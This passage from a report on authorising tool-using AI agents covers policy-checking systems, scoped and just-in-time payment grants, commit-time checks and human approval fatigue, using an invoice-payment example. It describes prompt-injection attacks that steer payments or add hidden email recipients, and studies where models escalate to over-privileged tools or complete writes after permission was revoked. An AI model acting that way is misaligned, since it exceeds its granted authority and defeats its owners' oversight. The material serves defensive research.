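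The solver is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from an old policy P to a new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), which means the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it removes more permissions than it adds.

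For each tool, the solver in effect searches for a call that the updated policy P′ allows and the current policy P refuses. If an update changes `amount <= 5000` to `amount == 4800`, no such call exists, so Progent applies the update without approval. If injected text causes the policy-writing model to add supplier 99, the update needs approval because P′ would allow a payment of one euro to that supplier and P would refuse it. Progent therefore guarantees that the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval, whatever the model proposes. In the email example, another message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model proposes adding the email-sending tool, the approver can refuse.

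Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the ASB rate to zero.

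On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. But the headline results come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Other settings gave these results on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
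| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Refusing every expansion gave slightly better security than approving them all, but it can stop an agent from finishing a task like Alice's. The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or accept a malicious address.

Automatic approval removes Progent's guarantee. The solver still identifies an expansion, but Progent applies it, so security depends on whether the policy-writing model resists the injected text it has just read. It usually did in these tests. Three attacks aimed at the update process, including one from an automated attack generator, raised the success rate only marginally. These results may overstate the security of automatic approval because many of AgentDojo's attacker goals are unrelated to the user's task. A policy based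 on the task will tend to block them, as the 2.5% attack success rate for the first policy alone suggests. An injected line that presents new bank details as part of processing an invoice would be a harder test.

Progent does not meet Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that rules never come from model output. The risk is greatest with automatic approval. A separate approver reduces it, but a model still writes the first policy and could make it too broad. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives the model a smaller role. A language model describes each proposed call using five attributes, two of which depend only on the user's request, and a fixed list of rules decides whether to allow the call. The first matching rule applies, and the last rule refuses everything else, including calls with invalid or incomplete descriptions.

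A company can also give Progent permanent rules that take priority over the task's policy. The task's policy cannot undo a permanent `forbid` rule, but it can allow a call that the permanent rules do not mention. The example company should therefore explicitly forbid `update_supplier` rather than just leave it out of its permanent rules.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, so they left out of their tests two AgentDojo attack goals that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. The duplicate payment is a similar case. Progent's conditions cover arguments but not payment history, so the example policy would allow a second payment of 4,800 euros unless an update withdrew the permission after the first.

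### Computing the permissions from scopes, text or past tasks

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish. It groups tool calls by the scopes that authorise them and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. The agent submits a plan, and an integer program, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, selects the smallest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The user approves any new scopes, much as they would approve a phone app's access to the camera. Software then checks each call against the granted scopes.

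On synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, proprietary language models chose the best set of permissions 70–83% of the time, compared with 20–34% for open models. The solver also identified six real connectors that had more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests required the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user.

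MiniScope treats the agent that writes the plan as untrusted. If an injected instruction added a call to the plan, MiniScope would ask the user for the scope to run it, and the defence would then depend on the user's decision. Once the user has granted a scope, MiniScope does not stop misuse within it, so a grant to propose payments would cover any supplier and any amount.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, address exactly this gap. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service works out for itself which call it should expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account. A language model at Chase translates the text into simple code, and ordinary software extracts the expected transfer:

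```
Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)
```

Chase also needs the real balance, and it cannot trust the agent to report it. Citi returns the balance in a signed envelope, which records the value and the call that produced it. Chase verifies Citi's signature and divides the balance by four, so if the balance is 1,200 dollars, it accepts a transfer of 300 dollars to Citi. If the agent asks for 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

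PAuth's test set had 100 tasks based largely on AgentDojo and 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning it would have asked the user about each one. With the original task wording, it authorised 71 of the 100 tasks. It authorised all 100 after Sharma and colleagues added the missing details to the vague ones.

In accounts payable, a clerk who asks the agent to process the morning's invoices gives no amounts, because they are in the suppliers' documents. PAuth represents each missing amount with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the payment service would ask the clerk about every payment. The agent can avoid this by rewriting the task to include the details and having the clerk sign it, but the clerk then has to check those details. PAuth also relies on each service's language model to translate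 the task correctly. Two of its developers inspected the translations for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but most of the tasks were clear and self-contained.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which permissions to grant an agent, based on a description of its task. The model makes this prediction before the task starts, subject to a fixed limit for the department. Noyan trained it on 500 synthetic requests to agents in a fictional company with six departments, and tested it on another 100 such requests. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15.

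Noyan measures exposure by weighting each permission from one to three according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of this exposure, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. Most of the permissions a department's agents hold are therefore unnecessary for any one task, at least in this fictional company.

The exposure figure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needs as an improvement, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in about 21% of tasks, or 23% with the department limits added. Noyan had decided beforehand that this rate should be below 10% for real deployment, and no version of the classifier met that standard. In practice, roughly one task in five would fail or require a request for more access. An attacker who can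 influence the task description could also cause the classifier to grant too much access.

Some of the errors came from permissions that were too broad. A single permission for reading databases accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. No classifier can separate harmless from sensitive reads if one permission covers both. The example company avoids this problem by using separate tools for orders and suppliers and limiting the fields each one returns.

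These systems' results are not directly comparable, because each uses its own tasks and definition of success. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

### Tasks with no single smallest set

MiniScope's solver returns one smallest set of permissions, but a task can have several such sets, none smaller than the others. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares permissions by the operations they allow. One grant is smaller than another if it allows only some of the other's operations. If each allows an operation the other does not, neither is smaller.

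Reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is an example. Two permissions are sufficient, and the agent needs only one:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about leaks might prefer the first grant, because it gives access to less data, while one worried about damage might prefer the second. Least privilege rules out any grant that allows everything another sufficient grant does and more, but it doesn't determine which of these two to choose.

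Xu searched the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for tasks with more than one smallest grant. These made up between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and 3.2% of Google tasks. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, so real agents may meet these cases more or less often.

A single privilege score can hide differences in how much access permissions give. Microsoft assigns its highest level, 4, to two permissions, either of which is enough to list and create OAuth permission grants. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where software can request an operation), and the other reaches 11. A solver that used only this score would treat them as equal.

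Xu also gave six leading models a mix of smallest and larger grants and asked them to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose one of the smallest in 99.0% of decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. In a separate test where every option was a smallest grant, the models chose a grant allowing the fewest operations 54.6% of the time, which rose to 79.9% when they were told how many operations each grant allowed.

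Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The company can also decide in advance whether it cares more about broad access or the power to make changes, and give that preference to the solver. Per-call rules reduce the problem further, because an enforcement point can restrict the agent to the operations the task needs, whichever permission it holds. But anyone who steals the token and bypasses the enforcement point can still do everything the permission allows.

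### Do agents choose the less powerful tool?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they may still leave it several ways to do its task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which one it chooses. Each of their 544 scenarios offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools, any of which can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database and bypass the usual checks.

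The lower-privilege tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. The agent has five turns. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which it uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried every lower-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in five scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

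Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Such training teaches a model to refuse harmful tasks, but every task in this test is legitimate.

An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool did help, but less so after errors. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, compared that instruction with labels in the tool descriptions, which gave each tool a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. They ran the same scenarios on eight models, with an error on the first call to each lower-privilege tool. The combination of labels and instruction achieved its highest rate of safe completion on GPT-5.2, at 65.8%, but its largest improvement was on Qwen3.5-397B:

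| Qwen3.5-397B | Used a higher-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools on this model, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried each lower-privilege tool once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one. Yang and colleagues' main measure does not count these cases, although retrying any of the lower-privilege tools would have worked. The instruction prevented more of these cases, probably because it tells the agent to retry at the same level. Labels about response time, which Parkinson and colleagues added as a control, did not reduce early use on any model.

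An agent that avoids powerful tools may still fail to finish the task. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in just 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9%. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For a payment agent, stopping is far better than bypassing a check, but a clerk then has to finish the job.

Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer lower privileges. They first showed the models worked examples, then rewarded them for completing tasks with lower-privilege tools and penalised them for escalating too soon. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. Some of that drop may also reflect delayed escalation, because the measure is the same.

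A model that still takes unnecessary power in 27% of scenarios after training is not a security control. The accounts-payable agent should not have a direct database tool if it can do its job through the normal payment system. Labels and instructions help when a company must keep a more powerful tool available. However, Parkinson and colleagues warn that the labels must come from a trusted source, because an attacker who can edit a tool's description could mark a dangerous tool as harmless.

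## Authorising one sensitive transaction at a time

After a company removes an agent's unnecessary permissions, the agent still has the ones its job requires. These may include releasing payments to suppliers, and money sent to the wrong account is hard to get back. For an action like this, the company can give the agent no standing permission and instead issue a just-in-time grant for each transaction.

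### From administrators to agents

Companies first used just-in-time access for human administrators, as part of privileged-access management. An administrator who can reset any password is an attractive target, and may need that power for only a few hours a month, so the company removes the standing privilege. When a server needs repair, the administrator requests the role, gives a reason, and perhaps waits for a colleague to approve. The administrator then receives the role for an hour or two, after which software withdraws it.

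An hour of access is too long for an agent, which can make hundreds of calls in that time and read text from many strangers between them. If the invoice agent could release payments from nine until ten, text in any invoice it opened during that hour could steer a payment. An agent's grant should cover one action with its details specified, rather than a role for a period as an administrator's does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise recommends making the authorisation decision at each tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start implicitly allows whatever follows.

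### Which actions need a grant

If every tool call needed approval, the approver would soon stop reading the requests. A company can instead ask four questions to decide which actions need approval. Can the company undo the action? How much is at stake, counting similar recent actions? Does it reach anyone outside the company? Does it change what somebody may do later, or where later payments go? A worrying answer to any one of them can be enough to require approval.

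| Action | Can the company undo it? | At stake | Reaches outsiders | Changes later authority | Needs a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | Nothing to undo | Little | No | No | No |
| Propose a payment | Yes, until release | Little | No | No | No |
| Release a payment | Rarely | 4,800 euros | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email a supplier | No | Varies | Yes | No | Yes, for a new address |
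| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but money may go out first | Every later payment | No | Yes | Yes, for a person only |

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) build a similar test into ASU, a gateway between an agent and its tools. ASU asks for approval when a recipient is new, when an amount exceeds a threshold, when the action is destructive, or when nobody has defined the tool's arguments. It can also ask when the agent acts without a request from a user, but Kodathala and colleagues don't count this check as a defence because the agent itself reports whether a user made a request.

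ASU also keeps a running total so that an attacker can't split one large payment into several that each stay below the threshold. By default, a user's agents can take five actions other than reading, or spend $200, in ten minutes before ASU requires a fresh approval. An accounts-payable department would need much higher limits. Keeping the total is harder when several agents draw on the same budget, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* lists shared purchase limits as an open challenge.

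One approval can cover more than one tool call. If releasing a payment takes one call to reserve the funds and another to send them, both calls carry out the same decision, so the clerk needs to approve the payment only once.

### Releasing the payment for invoice 1042

With just-in-time grants, the company would pay invoice 1042 as follows:

1. The agent calls `release_payment(invoice=1042)`. It has no permission to release payments, so the call goes to an approval service outside the model.
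2. The approval service looks up the order, the unpaid balance and the supplier's verified account. If the payment breaks company policy, the service refuses it without asking anyone.
3. The clerk sees a card on their phone with the amount, the supplier, the account number and a warning if the company has never paid that account before.
4. The clerk approves, and the phone signs a digest of the payment details. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The approval service then issues the grant.
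5. The payment service compares the grant with the request, marks the grant as used and releases the payment, all in one database transaction.

The card shows the account number, which was missing from the batch the clerk checked in the original fraud. It would also show the warning for the attacker's account.

The approval service has to build the approval request from the tool call. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. If the agent writes the approval request, it can describe the rest of the email accurately but leave out the blind copy.

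European payment rules, which Kodathala and colleagues take as their model, apply the same idea to people paying online. The payer must see the amount and the payee while approving, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

The grant for invoice 1042 would contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.example.com` | Company settings |
| `sub` | `clerk-204` | The clerk's login |
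| `act` | `invoice-agent` | The agent's certificate |
| `aud` | `https://payments.example.com` | Company settings |
| `iat`, `exp` | 09:59:00 and 10:00:00 | The approval service's clock |
| `jti` | `grant-1042-1` | A new number for each grant |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent software's key | The agent software |
| `type` | `payment_initiation` | Company settings |
| `actions` | `initiate` | The tool call |
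| `locations` | `https://payments.example.com` | Company settings |
| `instructedAmount` | EUR 4800.00 | The invoice, checked against the order |
| `creditorName` | Supplier 17 | The supplier record |
| `creditorAccount` | DE02100100109307118603 | The verified supplier record |
| `remittanceInformationUnstructured` | Invoice 1042, order PO-311 | The invoice and order records |
| `debtorAccount` | The company's payment account | Company settings |
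| `record_version` | 7 | The supplier database |
| `approval` | `approval-88`, with the signed digest | The clerk's phone |

The model supplies only the choice of action and the invoice number. The payment service uses `jti` to detect a grant it has already received, and `record_version` to detect any edits to the supplier's record since the clerk approved.

### Standards that carry the details

An ordinary OAuth scope such as `payments:release` has no field for an amount or a payee. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds a parameter, `authorization_details`, that holds both. The fields in the table from `type` to `remittanceInformationUnstructured` follow its example of a bank transfer. A company can add its own fields, such as `record_version`, but must define them first because the authorisation server must refuse a request that contains unknown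 fields.

The standard leaves some of the work to the company. A request that passes through a browser can change on the way, so the agent's software should sign it or send it directly to the authorisation server. There is also no standard way to tell whether a new request is broader than an earlier one. The payment fields do not restrict the token to one use, and the token in the standard's example lasts an hour, so the payment service must enforce single use itself.

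The IETF's draft extension *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let the payment service refuse a call and return the authorisation details it needs. The agent's software could then copy those details into its next request, without the model having to write them.

Step-up authentication, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), lets a service demand a stronger or more recent login. If the clerk logged in at eight and the payment service requires a login from the last five minutes, the service refuses the call and sends `max_age="300"`. The software has the clerk log in again and retries with a token that records when and how the clerk logged in. Renewing the token later doesn't change the recorded login time, so an agent cannot make an old login look recent. But the token shows only that the clerk was present, not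 that the clerk agreed to pay supplier 17.

This login normally takes place in a browser. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that agents often act long after the user's last session, so an approval request has to reach the person some other way. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for this. The payment details in their design can also be sent in a backchannel request, in which the authorisation server contacts the person's device directly.

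Signed payment mandates let other companies check an approval for themselves. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for agents that shop on someone's behalf, and later announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to that industry standards group. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, a payment mandate covers the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a mandate starts open, with limits such as a budget, and closes when it authorises a specific amount for a finished checkout.

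The merchant signs the final checkout, and both closed mandates contain the checkout's digest, so neither works for a different basket. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates on a screen that no language model controls. If the user is away, they sign open mandates in advance that name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates, and the companies involved check that those mandates stay within the user's limits. Each closed mandate works only once, but an open mandate can support several purchases if its terms allow.

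AP2's signatures protect a transaction only after somebody has signed it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker who controls catalogue text or tool results can influence what the agent puts in the basket, and the resulting mandate will still have a valid signature. The risk is greatest when the user is away, because nobody sees the final purchase before the agent signs for it.

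Kodathala and colleagues also tested AP2's sample code, which rejected every attempt to redirect a signed payment or exceed its terms. But its approval card shows a name the merchant chose, while the check uses the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user. Its budget limit also depends on the company's software to store and add up earlier spending. Without that running total, the code accepted two payments that each fitted the budget but together exceeded it.

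### Approvals that cover the wrong call

Many agent products pause for approval without making sure that the approved call is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks and products that run an agent's loop, and could test eight approval mechanisms for this flaw. Three ran only the approved call, one failed only against somebody who could write to its stored sessions, and four allowed the arguments to change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, so anyone with access to that state could change a payment after it was approved.

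In five of the runtimes, an approval also worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state. These are default behaviours, and a careful team could close several of the gaps.

Kodathala and colleagues then ran scripted attacks after a simulated person had approved a call. The attacks swapped the arguments, reused an approval, applied a standing grant to a new recipient, or redirected an approved file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval named only the session, and none succeeded against ASU. ASU stores the approved call and runs that stored copy, so the agent cannot change it. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows from this design.

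"Always allow" buttons create a similar problem over a longer period. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines eight agents that save approvals for later use, and finds that the saved rule records only part of what the user saw. After a user approves one `chmod` command, which changes who may use a file, a later `chmod` with different arguments can match the saved rule. In accounts payable, a saved rule to pay supplier 17 would still match after someone changed the supplier's bank account.

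### One approval, two payments

Even a single-use token can lead to a double payment. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe an agent with one confirmation to transfer 500 dollars. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the money moved, so it requests another token. If the approval service tracks only which tokens have been used, it issues a new one for the same confirmation, and the agent sends another 500 dollars.

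This can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Their solution is a permanent record of each confirmation and how many times the agent may use it. For invoice 1042 it would work like this:

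1. The approval service creates one record for `approval-88`, with a budget of one payment. If the agent asks again, the service returns the same record.
2. Before sending the payment, the service marks the record as prepared and gives it a fixed key. If two copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
3. The payment service receives the key with the request. If the reply gets lost, the retry uses the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result without paying again.
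4. When the receipt arrives, the approval service marks the record as committed.

Xu and colleagues found no duplicate payments or other repeated effects in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points. The three record-keeping steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average. Preventing duplicates depends on the receiving system honouring the key. If a bank's system ignores it, the company can avoid approving a payment twice but cannot be sure the bank won't make it twice.

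The approval service also has to recognise a repeated request even when its wording or formatting changes, for example from 4,800 to 4800.00. Rules specific to each tool reduced the share of repeats that got past the check from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### Checking authority as the change takes effect

A grant can match a request exactly and still be out of date. Suppose the clerk approves invoice 1042, then hears from supplier 17 that somebody has broken into its mailbox, and withdraws the approval. The amount, account and supplier record have not changed, so a payment service that checks only those will still pay.

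The agent's general permissions haven't changed, since it can still request payments for other invoices. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore uses separate version numbers for the agent's general authority and for the approvals behind particular actions. Withdrawing an approval can then cancel a single grant without affecting the rest of the agent's work.

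Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation. The system that makes the change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step, so nothing can change between the check and the payment. For invoice 1042, it would check five things:

| Condition | What must be true when the payment goes out | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | The clerk has not withdrawn the approval | Approval service |
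| Current facts | Supplier 17's record is still at version 7 | Supplier database |
| Finished dependencies | The warehouse has confirmed delivery | Warehouse system |
| An exact match | The payee, account, amount and reference are the approved ones | Payment service |
| A permitted path | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent | Workflow software |

All five must belong to one justification, meaning one approval and the conditions that apply to it. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

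| | Is the approval live? | Does it match the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes |
| Field-by-field check | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

Neither approval permits the change. But software that looks separately for a live approval and a current version will find both and let the change through. Every fact it uses is genuine, so checking signatures doesn't help. If J stands for a justification and s for a condition, the correct rule and the faulty one differ only in their order:

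- Correct: ∃J ∀s, or one justification meets every condition.
- Faulty: ∀s ∃J, or each condition has some justification that meets it.

Each service signs its statement together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The software enforces the correct rule by refusing to combine statements with different identifiers. The rule still allows a change that has another complete justification, so approval 4 would be enough by itself if it were still live.

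### Evidence for commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had already fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. Cursor, for instance, showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after what it covered had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script even after somebody had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen in real products but not how common they are. Two approvals were mixed only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

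In a coding experiment, agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and tried to publish it to production. In some runs, the owner revoked permission before publication without telling them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ran two tasks twice. When the system checked only the state of the code, all twelve revoked writes reached production. Commit-time authorisation blocked all twelve and still allowed all twelve writes in runs without a revocation. After a refusal, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in eleven cases and stopped in the other.

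The twelve unauthorised writes are unsurprising, because nothing in that version checked the permission. A separate experiment with business services tested whether the models would notice a change in authority for themselves. Their instructions said to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model had 36 runs in which the owner changed something partway through:

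| Model | Unauthorised completions without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5 followed the same pattern in the runs its provider did not block. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice that reached them, but an owner can revoke permission after the agent's last check. Qwen often sent its write before a notice could arrive.

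The extra check added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step, compared with a simpler authoriser that used the same evidence. The complete process took about 50 milliseconds.

Unwanted refusals may be a bigger problem for a company than the delay. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write advanced the version and invalidated the other fifteen approvals. In accounts payable, if every payment updates a "last paid" date in the supplier's record, supplier 17's second invoice of the morning will need a new approval. The company can avoid this by tying each approval to the version of the bank details rather than the whole record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless cases, while checks on a counter for the whole service refused all nine.

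Commit-time authorisation relies on the company's policy listing every fact that matters. If the policy omits the bank-details version, for example, the payment service will pay an account that changed after the approval. Every protected change must also go through the check, and the check and the change must happen as one step. The services that supply the facts must report them correctly and never reuse an identifier. Santos-Grueiro proved the method's guarantees in Lean under these conditions, but the proofs cover a model of the system and not the working code.

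### Why an expiry time is not enough

Approval and payment systems are often separate, so they cannot always check and pay in one step. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use grant from the approval service for one exact change. The payment service checks the reservation and uses it up as it pays, but doesn't recheck the clerk's approval. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked until it expired. If each system's clock can be wrong by up to ε, a reservation with lifetime τ could work for up to τ + 2ε after issue.

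Stopping a payment as soon as the clerk withdraws approval requires either a reservation that the approval service can cancel or a joint commit, in which the approval and payment systems agree at the moment of payment. Otherwise the company has to accept a short delay before the withdrawal takes effect and choose its length.

The grant can be very short-lived because the approval service can issue it after the clerk has answered, even if the answer takes half an hour. In Santos-Grueiro's cloud tests with sixteen workers changing separate records, at least 99.69% of changes finished within a 300-millisecond limit. The one-minute lifetime in the table for invoice 1042 is therefore probably longer than it needs to be, although a real payment service may be slower.

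A short lifetime offers little protection if the grant is too broad. At about 50 milliseconds per payment, software with a reusable grant to pay any supplier could make over a thousand payments in a minute. With the grant for invoice 1042, it could make only the payment the clerk approved.

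## Deciding who approves and how often to ask

The approval for invoice 1042 protects the company only if the clerk reads the card before pressing the button. The clerk may well read one card a day but probably won't read hundreds, and the company then has signed approvals for payments that nobody thought about.

Most agent products leave some of these decisions to people. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agents as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while running, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules. Automated review has since become more common. Most of the evidence on how well these controls work comes from coding agents, whose users approve shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) rather than payments.

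### What each kind of approval leaves out

A company can have someone approve each action or a whole plan, let users write standing rules, approve everything inside a sandbox automatically, or have another model review the agent's actions. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.

| Approach | What the approver sees | What the approver can miss |
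|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The next tool call, as a command or a short description | What the code behind a command does, and which earlier steps led to it |
| Approve a plan | The intended steps, before the agent starts | Details the agent finds later, and any departure from the plan |
| Write standing rules | General kinds of action, before any of them comes up | The recipient, amount and purpose of a particular action |
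| Approve automatically in a sandbox | Only requests to go outside the sandbox | Everything the agent does inside it |
| Have another model review | Usually the user's request and the tool call | The effects of the call, and anything the designers withhold from the model |

With plan approval, the clerk might approve a plan for the agent to match the morning's invoices and propose payments for those that match. The agent hasn't opened invoice 1042 yet, so the plan would be the same with or without the white line on it.

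People seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Some of that gap may exist because users also reject plans they dislike but don't consider dangerous.

### How people handle approval requests

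Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

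These reports can't show how often approval prevents harm, because a user who refuses a bad command has nothing to report.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, an effect known as approval fatigue. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.

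A test by Anthropic suggests that many people overestimate how carefully they read permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

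The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for its own reviewer. In a commentary on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts work badly but notes that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They may do so out of habit, but most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

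### When users write the rules

Standing rules should reduce prompts, because the user decides once how to treat a whole category of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

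Some participants approved every action. Others saw only actions a model had flagged. The rest wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model flagged actions first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
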